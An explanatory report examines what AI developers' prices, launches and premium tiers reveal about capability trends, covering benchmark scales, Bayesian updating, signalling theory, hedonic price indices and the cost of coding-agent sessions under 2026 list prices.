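# Whether pricing, product launches and other commercial signals reveal AI capability trends

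## What prices, launches and product choices can tell an outsider

Companies that develop AI models publish what they charge, when they release a model, which products they sell and sometimes how much they earn. They publish much less about their strongest unreleased models. Forecasters who want to know how fast AI is improving, and how dangerous it is becoming, therefore use the commercial record as indirect evidence. The research institute Epoch AI collects some of this evidence in a public database, described in *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), which covers the main developers' revenue, funding, staff, usage and spending on computing.

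On 9 June 2026 the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, priced at $10 per million input tokens (units of text) and $50 per million output tokens. The programmer Simon Willison noted the same day that this was twice the price of Anthropic's four previous Opus models. The higher price alone doesn't show that capability is growing faster than before, though a company might double its price because it has something much better to sell.

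Anthropic presented the price as a reduction. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts it at "less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview", a model the company had offered since April only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure firms. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the company was already charging the same $10 and $50 for that model's fast mode. Fast mode is the ordinary Opus 4.8 producing text more quickly, so a doubled price can buy speed with no gain in capability.

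### The units of price and of capability

Software firms and other heavy users send their work to a model through an API, an interface between programs, and pay by the token, which is often part of a word. The list price is the rate the developer posts publicly, before discounts and private agreements. Many individuals pay a monthly subscription instead. A developer can change what a subscription includes without changing the list price, so anyone watching only the list price can miss a shortage of computing capacity. For example, Anthropic planned to give subscribers Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, then make them pay for it separately until the company had enough computing capacity.

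Even a model's list price consists of several rates, which can change by different amounts. Fable 5.2, the November 2026 successor to Fable 5, costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million of output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Both rates are a fifth lower than Fable 5's. The rate for cache reads, meaning earlier conversation text that the model reuses, fell by four fifths, from $1 to $0.20. The bill for a finished job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and Fable 5.2 uses a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per test task at the highest effort setting. Price indices, which track the cost of a fixed level of capability over time, have to account for both the separate rates and the number of tokens used.

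Capability here means what a model can do, as shown by tests or by work completed. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, whether or not the public can use it. The most common test is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score. Benchmarks give different measures of how large a step Fable 5 was. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, gave it 64.9 on an index built from ten benchmarks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* calculated this as a 5.7 percent gain over Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a 20-point gap on a coding benchmark, the largest jump between consecutive frontier releases that Mercor had recorded on that test.

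| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index (ten benchmarks) | about 61.4 | 64.9 | The Decoder |
| GDPval-AA (office work, Elo rating) | 1,890 | 1,932 | The Decoder |
| APEX-SWE (coding, share solved) | 45.3% | 65.5% | Mercor |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157.7 | 162.5 | Epoch AI |

Percentage differences between Elo ratings mean very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The two ratings differ by 2.2 percent, or 42 points. Under the standard formula, a 42-point lead means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 56 times in 100.

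The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to put many benchmarks on one scale. It rests on a simple model of test-taking:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the overlapping results of many models on 41 benchmarks. The unit is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values fix the scale for the rest.

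The June launch looks fairly ordinary on the ECI. According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5's 4.8-point lead over Opus 4.8 equals about four months of progress. That lead is only over another Anthropic model, though, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April. Fable 5 came at a doubled price, but its score is almost exactly on Epoch's trend line, which stands at just under 162 for the day of the launch. The fit includes Fable 5, but leaving it out lowers the line by less than 0.2 points.

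METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different kind of measure, the 50% time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a fitted curve gives the AI an even chance of success. Length is the time a human expert needs, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than real work. METR is also running out of hard tasks and warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35 percent.

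These scales can give very different pictures of the same progress. Epoch AI notes that when the ECI came out, 5 points on it matched roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth. The same models therefore form a straight line on a chart of the ECI and an exponential curve on a chart of time horizons. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the central estimate of the time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve, which, taken literally, would be a larger gain than all previous progress in AI. On the ECI, that step was five points, from 150 to 155. Each scale's unit rests on an assumption, and no outside standard exists for deciding which unit is right. Benchmark designers also choose problems that separate the current models, so new tests can make it look as if the models have changed.

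A forecaster needs to decide how to measure progress before interpreting any signal, because under a vague definition any launch can count as confirmation. For instance, "faster than trend" could mean that the best public ECI score rises by more than 14 points over the next twelve months.

Commercial evidence appeals partly because people doubt benchmarks. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests looking at usage, economic impact and what people are willing to pay, though it notes that these lag and are harder to measure.

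Testing models on real work is another check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Four things an observer may want to infer

An outsider might use the Fable 5 launch to learn about the models on sale, the company's unreleased models, its expectations, or risk. Evidence about one of these can be useless for judging another.

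Capability is easiest to judge for models on sale, because anyone with an account can test them. Artificial Analysis and Mercor both tested Fable 5 before its release. A forecaster who has the test scores learns almost nothing more about the model from its price.

Commercial signals reveal less about unreleased models. A launch shows the minimum capability a developer has, but not how much more capable its private models are. Fable 5 raised that minimum less than it seemed to, because Anthropic had already described Mythos Preview in April and judged the new generation "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" that model in most cases. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public model came less than three months after the restricted one. An outsider who concluded in June that private capability had just jumped was therefore about two months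 late.

Anthropic wrote that it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", and its limits on subscribers are consistent with that. The limits are decent evidence about expected demand and scarce capacity, but they have no clear bearing on whether Anthropic thought capability would grow faster.

Risk depends on what a model can do in dangerous fields, who can use it and how well its safeguards hold. Price doesn't help an outsider judge that risk. Anthropic charged the same $10 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, although Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity and most of biology to the weaker Opus 4.8.

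### How far a signal should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. A forecaster multiplies the prior odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a probability of 1 in 3 to faster-than-trend progress over the next year. A developer then launches a premium tier priced well above its ordinary product. The forecaster thinks such a launch has a probability of 0.6 if progress is faster than trend and 0.5 if it is not, a ratio of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The prior odds are 1 to 2, or 0.5, so the new odds are 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The forecaster's probability of faster-than-trend progress therefore rises from about 33 percent to 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 percent.

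Of 300 hypothetical years, 100 have fast progress, and 60 of those have a premium tier. Of the other 200, 100 also have a premium tier. Progress is therefore fast in 60 of the 160 years with a premium tier.

A common mistake is to consider only how well premium tiers fit with fast progress. They fit nearly as well with a larger model that costs more to run, or with a shortage of chips. Artificial Analysis thought Fable 5 might well be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models, based on its score on a test of factual knowledge.

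A year without a premium tier is also evidence. The ratio is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so belief should fall to about 29 percent. If a forecaster raises the estimate at every launch and never lowers it between launches, it will drift upwards whatever happens.

A small error in the estimates can also reverse what a small ratio implies. If companies launch premium tiers in ordinary years with probability 0.65, rather than the forecaster's estimate of 0.5, the ratio drops below 1 and the same launch becomes weak evidence *against* fast progress. Nobody knows these probabilities to within 0.15, so a ratio of 1.2 is close to no evidence. A single signal would need a ratio of 2 to move the forecaster from a 1 in 3 chance to even odds. Several weak signals can together have the same effect if they do not all stem from one cause.

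As of 1 September, no public model released after Fable 5's June launch had scored higher than it in Epoch AI's data, while the trend line had risen by about three points. Twelve weeks is too short to show a slowdown, and each score is uncertain by about three points either way.

### When an action reveals a belief

Economists have three ideas about how to infer what someone knows from what they do or say. People use all three in arguments about AI companies, often leaving out the conditions the ideas depend on.

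In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying what buyers want through what they choose when they could have afforded something else, an approach now called revealed preference. Forecasters stretch the idea from wants to beliefs, reasoning that a company that expected a breakthrough would act like it. This works only if the company had a real alternative and the observer already knows what the company wants. Suppose a company funds a project costing $1 billion. The decision implies that the company puts the chance of success above 10 percent if success would be worth $10 billion, but only above 1 percent if success would be worth $100 billion. An observer who sees only the spending cannot tell whether the company is confident or sees a long shot with an enormous prize. The argument that OpenAI would not have bothered with its video app Sora if it had expected transformative AI soon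 has the same weakness.

The idea of costly signalling comes from Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market. In his example, an employer cannot tell which workers are good. A good worker is worth 2 to the employer and a weak one is worth 1. Schooling up to level *y* costs a weak worker *y* but a good worker only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches level *y* and 1 to everyone else. If *y* is between 1 and 2, a weak worker does better without schooling (2 − *y* is less than 1) and a good worker does better with it (2 − *y*/2 is more than 1). Schooling then identifies the good workers even if it teaches them nothing.

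An expensive signal is credible only if sending it is worthwhile for those who have the hidden quality and not for those who lack it. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* makes the same point about states in a dispute. A high price meets this condition for the model on sale, because a company that charged double for a poor model would lose customers who can try a rival's. It doesn't meet the condition for unreleased models. If two companies had equally good public models and one was hiding a far stronger model, both would lose about the same sales by charging $10. Price is therefore a credible signal mainly of the quality of released models, which outsiders can test for themselves.

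Cheap talk is a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and that commits nobody to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can still carry information when the interests of speaker and listener are close enough, and that they carry less as those interests diverge. A developer that wants customers and investors has a reason to describe every model as a major advance. Its statements deserve more weight when they run against that interest, as when Anthropic called Opus 4.8's improvement over its predecessor "modest but tangible". They also deserve more weight when the listener can soon check them. In late May Anthropic told customers to expect Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks", and Fable 5 arrived twelve days later. A record of whether developers keep such promises is useful.

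AI companies often fail to meet these conditions because they act for several reasons at once and in front of several audiences. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signals in general can be noisy and confuse some of those who receive them. A company may set a price to cover the cost of a larger model, to hold back demand it cannot serve, or to sort customers by what they can afford. An outsider who sees only the price cannot separate these reasons, and Anthropic's prices show how misleading it would have been to treat a higher price as a sign of faster progress. On 24 July the company released Claude Opus 5, which scored within a point of Fable 5 on the ECI at half the price ($5 and $25, according to AnotherWrapper's *Claude Fable 5 vs Claude Opus 5*). In November it released a Fable model that scored higher than the previous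 one, and cut the line's price to $8 and $40. Anyone following that rule would have raised their forecast in June and lowered it in November, although the models got better both times.

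## How fast the price of a fixed capability is falling

The price of a single model can rise or fall while models improve, so researchers often track the price of a given level of capability, whichever company sells it. Their estimates of how fast that price falls range from about 40 percent a year to thirteenfold a year. Most of these estimates are competent, but they measure different things, so a forecaster who quotes one needs to know what it measures.

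### The cheapest route to a fixed score

The simplest way to measure how fast a capability gets cheaper is to choose a benchmark and a score, then find the lowest cost per question among all the models that reach that score on a given date. Repeating this for later dates gives a line, and its slope on a logarithmic scale is the rate of decline.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. One such score is 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could reach it for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question. The price had fallen 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year.

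The average fall across the benchmarks is much slower, at 47 percent a quarter. At that rate, about 8 percent of the price remains after a year, a thirteenfold fall. The price in the GPQA example probably fell faster because models had only recently reached that score. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given capability level falls 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32 percent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something no rival offers. If they are right, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology.

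### Matched-model and hedonic indices

Statistical agencies more often use a matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from month to month. A new product enters the comparison only after it has two prices. A hedonic index instead uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changed.

An invented market with three models shows the difference.

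| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | $1 | $1 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 3 | not yet on sale | $2 |

The matched-model index doesn't change, because A and B keep their prices and C has no earlier price. But a buyer who needs a capability of at least 2 paid $4 in year 1 and can pay $2 in year 2, so the cheapest-route method gives a 50 percent fall.

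The hedonic regression has this form:

log p = α + βθ + δ + ε

Here p is a model's price in a given period and θ is its capability. β is how much the log of the price rises with each point of capability, and δ is a separate number for each period, shared by every model on sale in it. α is a constant and ε is whatever the regression can't explain. The change in δ from one period to the next is the price change at constant capability. It also equals

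change in average log price − β × change in average capability

In the example, the average log price stays the same because the geometric mean is $2 in both years. Average capability rises from 1.5 to 2. The regression gives a β of 0.55, so each extra point of capability goes with a price about 74 percent higher. The change in δ is 0 − 0.55 × 0.5, or about −0.28, so the price of a fixed capability falls by 24 percent.

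So the same five prices give a fall of zero, 24 or 50 percent. The hedonic figure is lower than the cheapest-route figure because the regression includes B, which is still on sale at $4, even though no well-informed buyer would choose it.

### The main estimates on one scale

The published estimates come as percentages, multiples and logs. Natural logs are the easiest common scale because log changes over successive periods can be added. A thirteenfold fall in price is a log fall of ln 13 = 2.56. A 71 percent fall leaves 29 percent of the price, so it is a log fall of −ln 0.29 = 1.24. For small changes, logs and percentages are nearly equal.

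The most careful index for the whole market shows one of the slowest declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted API prices, most from archived web pages, and matched them with capability estimates for each model based on 4,605 benchmark results. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the hedonic index fell entirely because better models were sold at similar prices.

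*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models by changing one line of text. Its hedonic price index gives more weight to models that process more tokens, and holds constant a model's speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether it is open-weight. The index fell 71 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. The average price paid per token fell only 17 percent a year, so buyers took most of the gain as better models rather than lower prices.

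In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, then regressed the log of that cost on the model's score and the date. Their main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beats on both score and cost. For the remaining models, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, they had only 13 data points, and the 90 percent interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

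| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Fall per year, in logs | Same fall as a multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, matched-model | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Token prices of existing models | 0.07 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | Token prices, all models | 0.51 | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | Token prices, weighted by use | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | Benchmark cost, best-value models | 1.67 | 5.3 |
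| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | Benchmark cost, best-value models | 2.46 | 11.7 |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Cost per question, cheapest model | 2.56 | 13 |

The estimates imply very different prices after only two years. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives the example of an AI that can do a certain programming job perfectly, but only for $50,000. Two years later, the same job would cost about $18,000 at Zhu's hedonic rate, $4,200 at Zhang and colleagues' rate and $300 at Roodman and Bye's rate.

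### Why the estimates differ

Following only the best-value models explains part of the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues include every model, the annual price fall is 3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7.0-fold instead of 11.7-fold on AIME, a difference of 0.3 to 0.5 in natural logs. They think the developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed.

But the cheapest models in Zhu's data also got cheaper fairly slowly. The log of the lowest price per token fell by 0.46 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by 0.84 among those above the 75th percentile. Both thresholds were below the best models of the time, and lower capability levels seem to get cheaper more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. An estimate that focuses on capability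 levels near the frontier will therefore show a much faster price decline than one that covers the whole market.

The measured rate also depends on the period chosen, because the price falls in steps. Half of the cumulative fall in Zhu's index comes in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's small GPT-5 versions first appear in the price data. Starting the series one month later lowers the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the figure in the first version of the paper. Zhu later dropped that month because its prices came from a different source, and models with a price in both July and August showed a median change of zero.

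Zhu's index rose by an estimated 0.05 from January to July 2026, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. Other series have flat stretches too. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Epoch AI's cost series for FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Half a year without a fall is therefore not enough to conclude that the trend has changed.

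Earlier periods do not always give faster rates. The OECD's index, which covers more kinds of model than text and code, fell about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. Zhu converts this to a decline of 0.88 a year in natural logs, which is within the range of Zhu's own estimates. The highest published rates come from an earlier Epoch AI study, Cottier and colleagues (2025), which found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the performance threshold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures to later data, many more models per benchmark and the inclusion of token use.

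Weighting by use also makes the fall faster, at least on OpenRouter. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu finds a fall of 1.94 without weights and 3.07 with them. Even the unweighted figure is almost four times the 0.51 for the full panel, though it comes from a single year and a different estimator. Usage data therefore change the estimate partly by limiting it to models that have usage records. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, and half of the classified traffic is programming. Companies with negotiated contracts are absent, and they may be slower to switch to a better deal.

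Matched-model indices differ from all of these because developers rarely change a model's price once it is on sale. Zhang and colleagues find a change in only 3.5 percent of weekly observations. Their matched-model index, weighted by tokens, rises by about 11 percent a year because launch discounts on two popular models ended. A matched-model index is a poor guide to progress in a market where improvement comes through new products.

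### How much depends on the capability scale

A hedonic index requires measuring how much better one model is than another, as well as which is better. Zhu's scale uses a statistical model of test-taking similar to the one behind the ECI, and ten older benchmarks link early AI models to recent ones. If questions from one of those benchmarks leaked into training data, later models would score above their true ability, and the distances between models on the scale would be wrong.

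Zhu looked for signs of leaked questions by comparing models of similar estimated capability from different release years. On six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the test, these models scored differently depending on their release year, as they would if questions had leaked. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of the models (the rank correlation is 0.998), but it slows the estimated fall in price. The size of that change depends on how uncertainty in each model's capability score is handled.

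| Treatment of uncertain capability scores | All ten benchmarks | Six suspect benchmarks removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated random draws from each model's plausible range (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Uncertain scores moved towards those of models that entered in the same month | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Best estimate taken as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

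The random draws add noise that weakens the link between capability and price, which lowers β and slows the measured fall. Removing the suspect benchmarks also slows the measured fall by lowering β. When the best estimates are treated as exact, β drops from 1.00 to 0.48 per standard deviation of capability, while the rise in average capability barely changes. The same improvement in the models is then worth about half as much in price.

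These results don't prove that the questions leaked. Models from different years differ in more than their exposure to old tests, and Zhu points out that the same audit both identified the suspects and measured the effect of removing them. A more direct test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten benchmarks are older than almost every model in the data. The audit does show that two scales can rank models almost identically and still give price trends that differ by a factor of two. Zhu's ranking also correlates at 0.93 with the ECI, which supports the order of the models but doesn't settle the distances between them.

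Estimates based on a single public benchmark may overstate how fast the price of a capability is falling. A small, cheap model trained on questions like those in GPQA Diamond can score 75 percent without the general ability that an expensive model needed for that score a year earlier. A method that tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score would count the whole difference in price as a fall in the price of the same capability.

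### The price of a completed task

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models, which produce long chains of working before they answer, on nine kinds of task. In 21.8 percent of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78 percent below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22 percent more across all the tasks because it used more tokens.

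A per-token price index can also understate how fast the cost of a capability is falling, because token use can fall over time. To reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell roughly threefold over the eight months, after allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token. These figures imply that the price per token almost tripled, so comparing token prices alone would have suggested that this capability had become more expensive.

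Zhu also tried to build an index of price per completed task. Its three versions give a rise of 0.31 a year, a rise of 0.79 and a fall of 0.48, and all three intervals include zero. Zhu withdrew a per-task result from the paper's first version. The data are very thin because Artificial Analysis measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to assume the same figure for every earlier month. The series also contain only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data. Zhu concludes that this overlap is too small to test Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure. Nor are the series evidence that the price per task stopped falling.

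Studies that do measure the cost per question or task find large falls, but of different sizes. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from a software consultancy, uses Artificial Analysis' cost per task and finds a fall of about 30-fold in a year. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average cost of getting one correct answer, including failed attempts. Gundlach and colleagues report that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on a harder one. Roodman and Bye's own rates range from 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The evidence that the cost per benchmark question is falling is therefore strong, but the estimates vary too much to single out 13-fold a year as the rate.

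A benchmark question is also much simpler than a job. One reader of the article by Roodman and Bye objected that real work includes retries, checking and a person who approves the result, and expected the total cost of a job to fall much more slowly. That seems likely. If the AI accounts for $50 of a $100 job and a human reviewer for the rest, a thirteenfold fall in the AI's cost lowers the total only to about $54.

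### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

Prices can fall because models need less computation, because computation gets cheaper or because sellers accept lower margins. Forecasters mostly care about the first of these, since better algorithms can also help developers build stronger models. Gundlach and colleagues try to isolate it by treating the annual fall as a product:

total fall = algorithms × hardware × competition

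Anyone with suitable computers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore assume that none of the fall in open-weight prices is due to competition. Among best-value open-weight models, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Gundlach and colleagues also assume that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30 percent a year, so they divide both figures by 1.43. This leaves 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold, which they report as algorithmic progress of about threefold a year. With a competition factor of 1.15 included, the total price fall on GPQA Diamond is 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15 = 5.3-fold a year. The competition factor on AIME is about 2.5, so competition would have mattered far more there.

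The first assumption is that open-weight prices follow costs. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, gives the usual reasoning that if prices were well above cost, new firms could make money by undercutting the sellers. A comment on the LessWrong copy gives a counterexample. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was among the cheapest sellers of its own open-weight models, yet it reported a theoretical profit of 545 percent of cost, which implies prices more than six times cost. However, DeepSeek ignored discounts in its calculation and priced all use at the rate of its more expensive model.

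A high margin doesn't distort the trend if it stays constant, but a shrinking one does. If competition removed a margin of that size over two years, that alone would lower prices about 2.5-fold a year. This would account for most of the algorithmic part of the 4.6-fold fall, reducing it from 3.2-fold to about 1.3-fold. Nobody has shown that margins fell that far across the market. Sales below cost, which one commenter on Roodman and Bye's article raised, create the same uncertainty, because prices can fall without any gain in efficiency if investors are paying for part of each answer.

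The hardware figure matters less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rahman whose title gives 30 percent as the annual improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 on that basis puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. It would be 2.3-fold if the cost of the hardware that serves models halved every year. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) attributes almost none of the price decline to hardware, but it uses 62 hand-collected prices and attributes any unexplained change, including changes in margins, to technology.

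The result is most sensitive to the choice of models. When the sample includes every open-weight model, not just those that improved on earlier ones, the annual fall on GPQA Diamond is only 1.2-fold. Adjusting for hardware reduces it to 0.85-fold, which would mean that algorithms got worse. The adjusted figure on AIME is 1.9-fold. Selecting only models that improved on earlier ones is a reasonable way to measure how fast best practice advances, but it also makes some improvement almost certain. Even with that selection, the 90 percent interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

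"Algorithmic" is also a broad term here, covering better training data and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Much of the fall may therefore come from copying what expensive models can already do. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a far faster fall in the computation needed to train a model that matches an earlier one. Threefold is a reasonable central guess for gains in the efficiency of running models, but not of training them.

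### Falling prices and progress at the frontier

A fixed-capability price trend measures how quickly developers learn to supply an existing ability more cheaply, and how soon more people can afford it. The cost of frontier performance can rise over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any given score fell. In their example, the price of computation falls tenfold but the next small improvement needs a hundred times more of it, so the best available result costs ten times as much.

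If costs had stayed constant, GPQA Diamond scores among best-value models would have improved about half as fast, by one estimate. Extra spending explains much less of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where the frontier moved only 12 to 14 percent faster than the estimated cost-adjusted trend.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises the same concern about METR's time horizons. Over seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold, so the cost of the best performance may have grown exponentially too. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, an analysis of METR's data on LessWrong, compares the AI's cost with a human's for the same task and finds that the ratio has not risen from one frontier model to the next. The total cost can grow simply because the tasks are longer. With spending limited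 to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. For METR's tasks, at least, higher spending doesn't seem to account for most of the progress.

Token prices of the most expensive models can't replace this kind of measurement. Du finds that they show almost no trend, while those of cheap models halve in about 13 months. But Du defines these flagship models as those that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model leaves the group if its price falls below that level. This hides part of any fall in flagship prices.

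In the first seven months of 2026, Zhu's price index was flat, while the best public ECI score kept rising on trend. New models were more capable but, on average, correspondingly more expensive. A forecaster who used the index to measure AI progress would have wrongly concluded that progress had stalled.

The price of today's capability could keep falling even if the best models stopped improving, because developers could go on distilling them into smaller ones for years. A price trend is therefore less useful for judging whether the best models are improving than for estimating when an ability that few customers have now will reach many. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If a frontier model acquires a dangerous ability, that lag and the fall in price limit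 how long high cost alone will keep most people from using it.

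## What a single price change or premium tier shows

Price indices average over many models, but forecasters often have to judge a single change on the day it happens. In the second half of 2026, a major developer changed a price or launched a model at a new price about every two weeks. A cut can come from better engineering, a smaller model or a rival's discount, and some of these causes are unrelated to how fast AI is improving. A forecaster needs to know how much the price changed before looking for the cause, and the headline figures can be badly misleading.

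### What a working session costs

Developers advertise one price for input and one for output, but most of the cost of running a coding agent comes from cache reads. This is because an agent works in many steps, and each step uses the whole conversation so far as input.

Suppose a coding session uses 10 million cache-read tokens, 0.1 million new input tokens and 0.05 million output tokens. At Fable 5's prices it costs

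10 × $1 + 0.1 × $10 + 0.05 × $50 = $13.50

On 1 September Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at the same $10 and $50, but with cache reads at $0.25:

10 × $0.25 + 0.1 × $10 + 0.05 × $50 = $6.00

The bill falls by 56 percent although neither headline price changed. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same headline prices of $10 and $50, but with cache reads at $1, so the session costs more than twice as much on Astra.

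*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) estimates that the cut in Fable's cache rate lowered the cost of using the model by 70 to 75 percent. The estimate assumes that cache reads make up 96 to 99 percent of a coding agent's spending. In the session above, they are 98.5 percent of the tokens but only 74 percent of the bill, because output costs 50 times as much per token. The saving therefore depends on how much output the agent produces.

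The table applies the same session to the main list prices of the period, most of them from Woolf's timeline.

| Date (2026) | Model or change | Input / output / cache read, per million tokens | Cost of the session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1 | $13.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $7.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $1.40 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2.70 |
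| 24 July | Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $6.75 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, cut | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.28 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $5.40 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $6.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 / $1 | $13.50 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $3.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2.70 |
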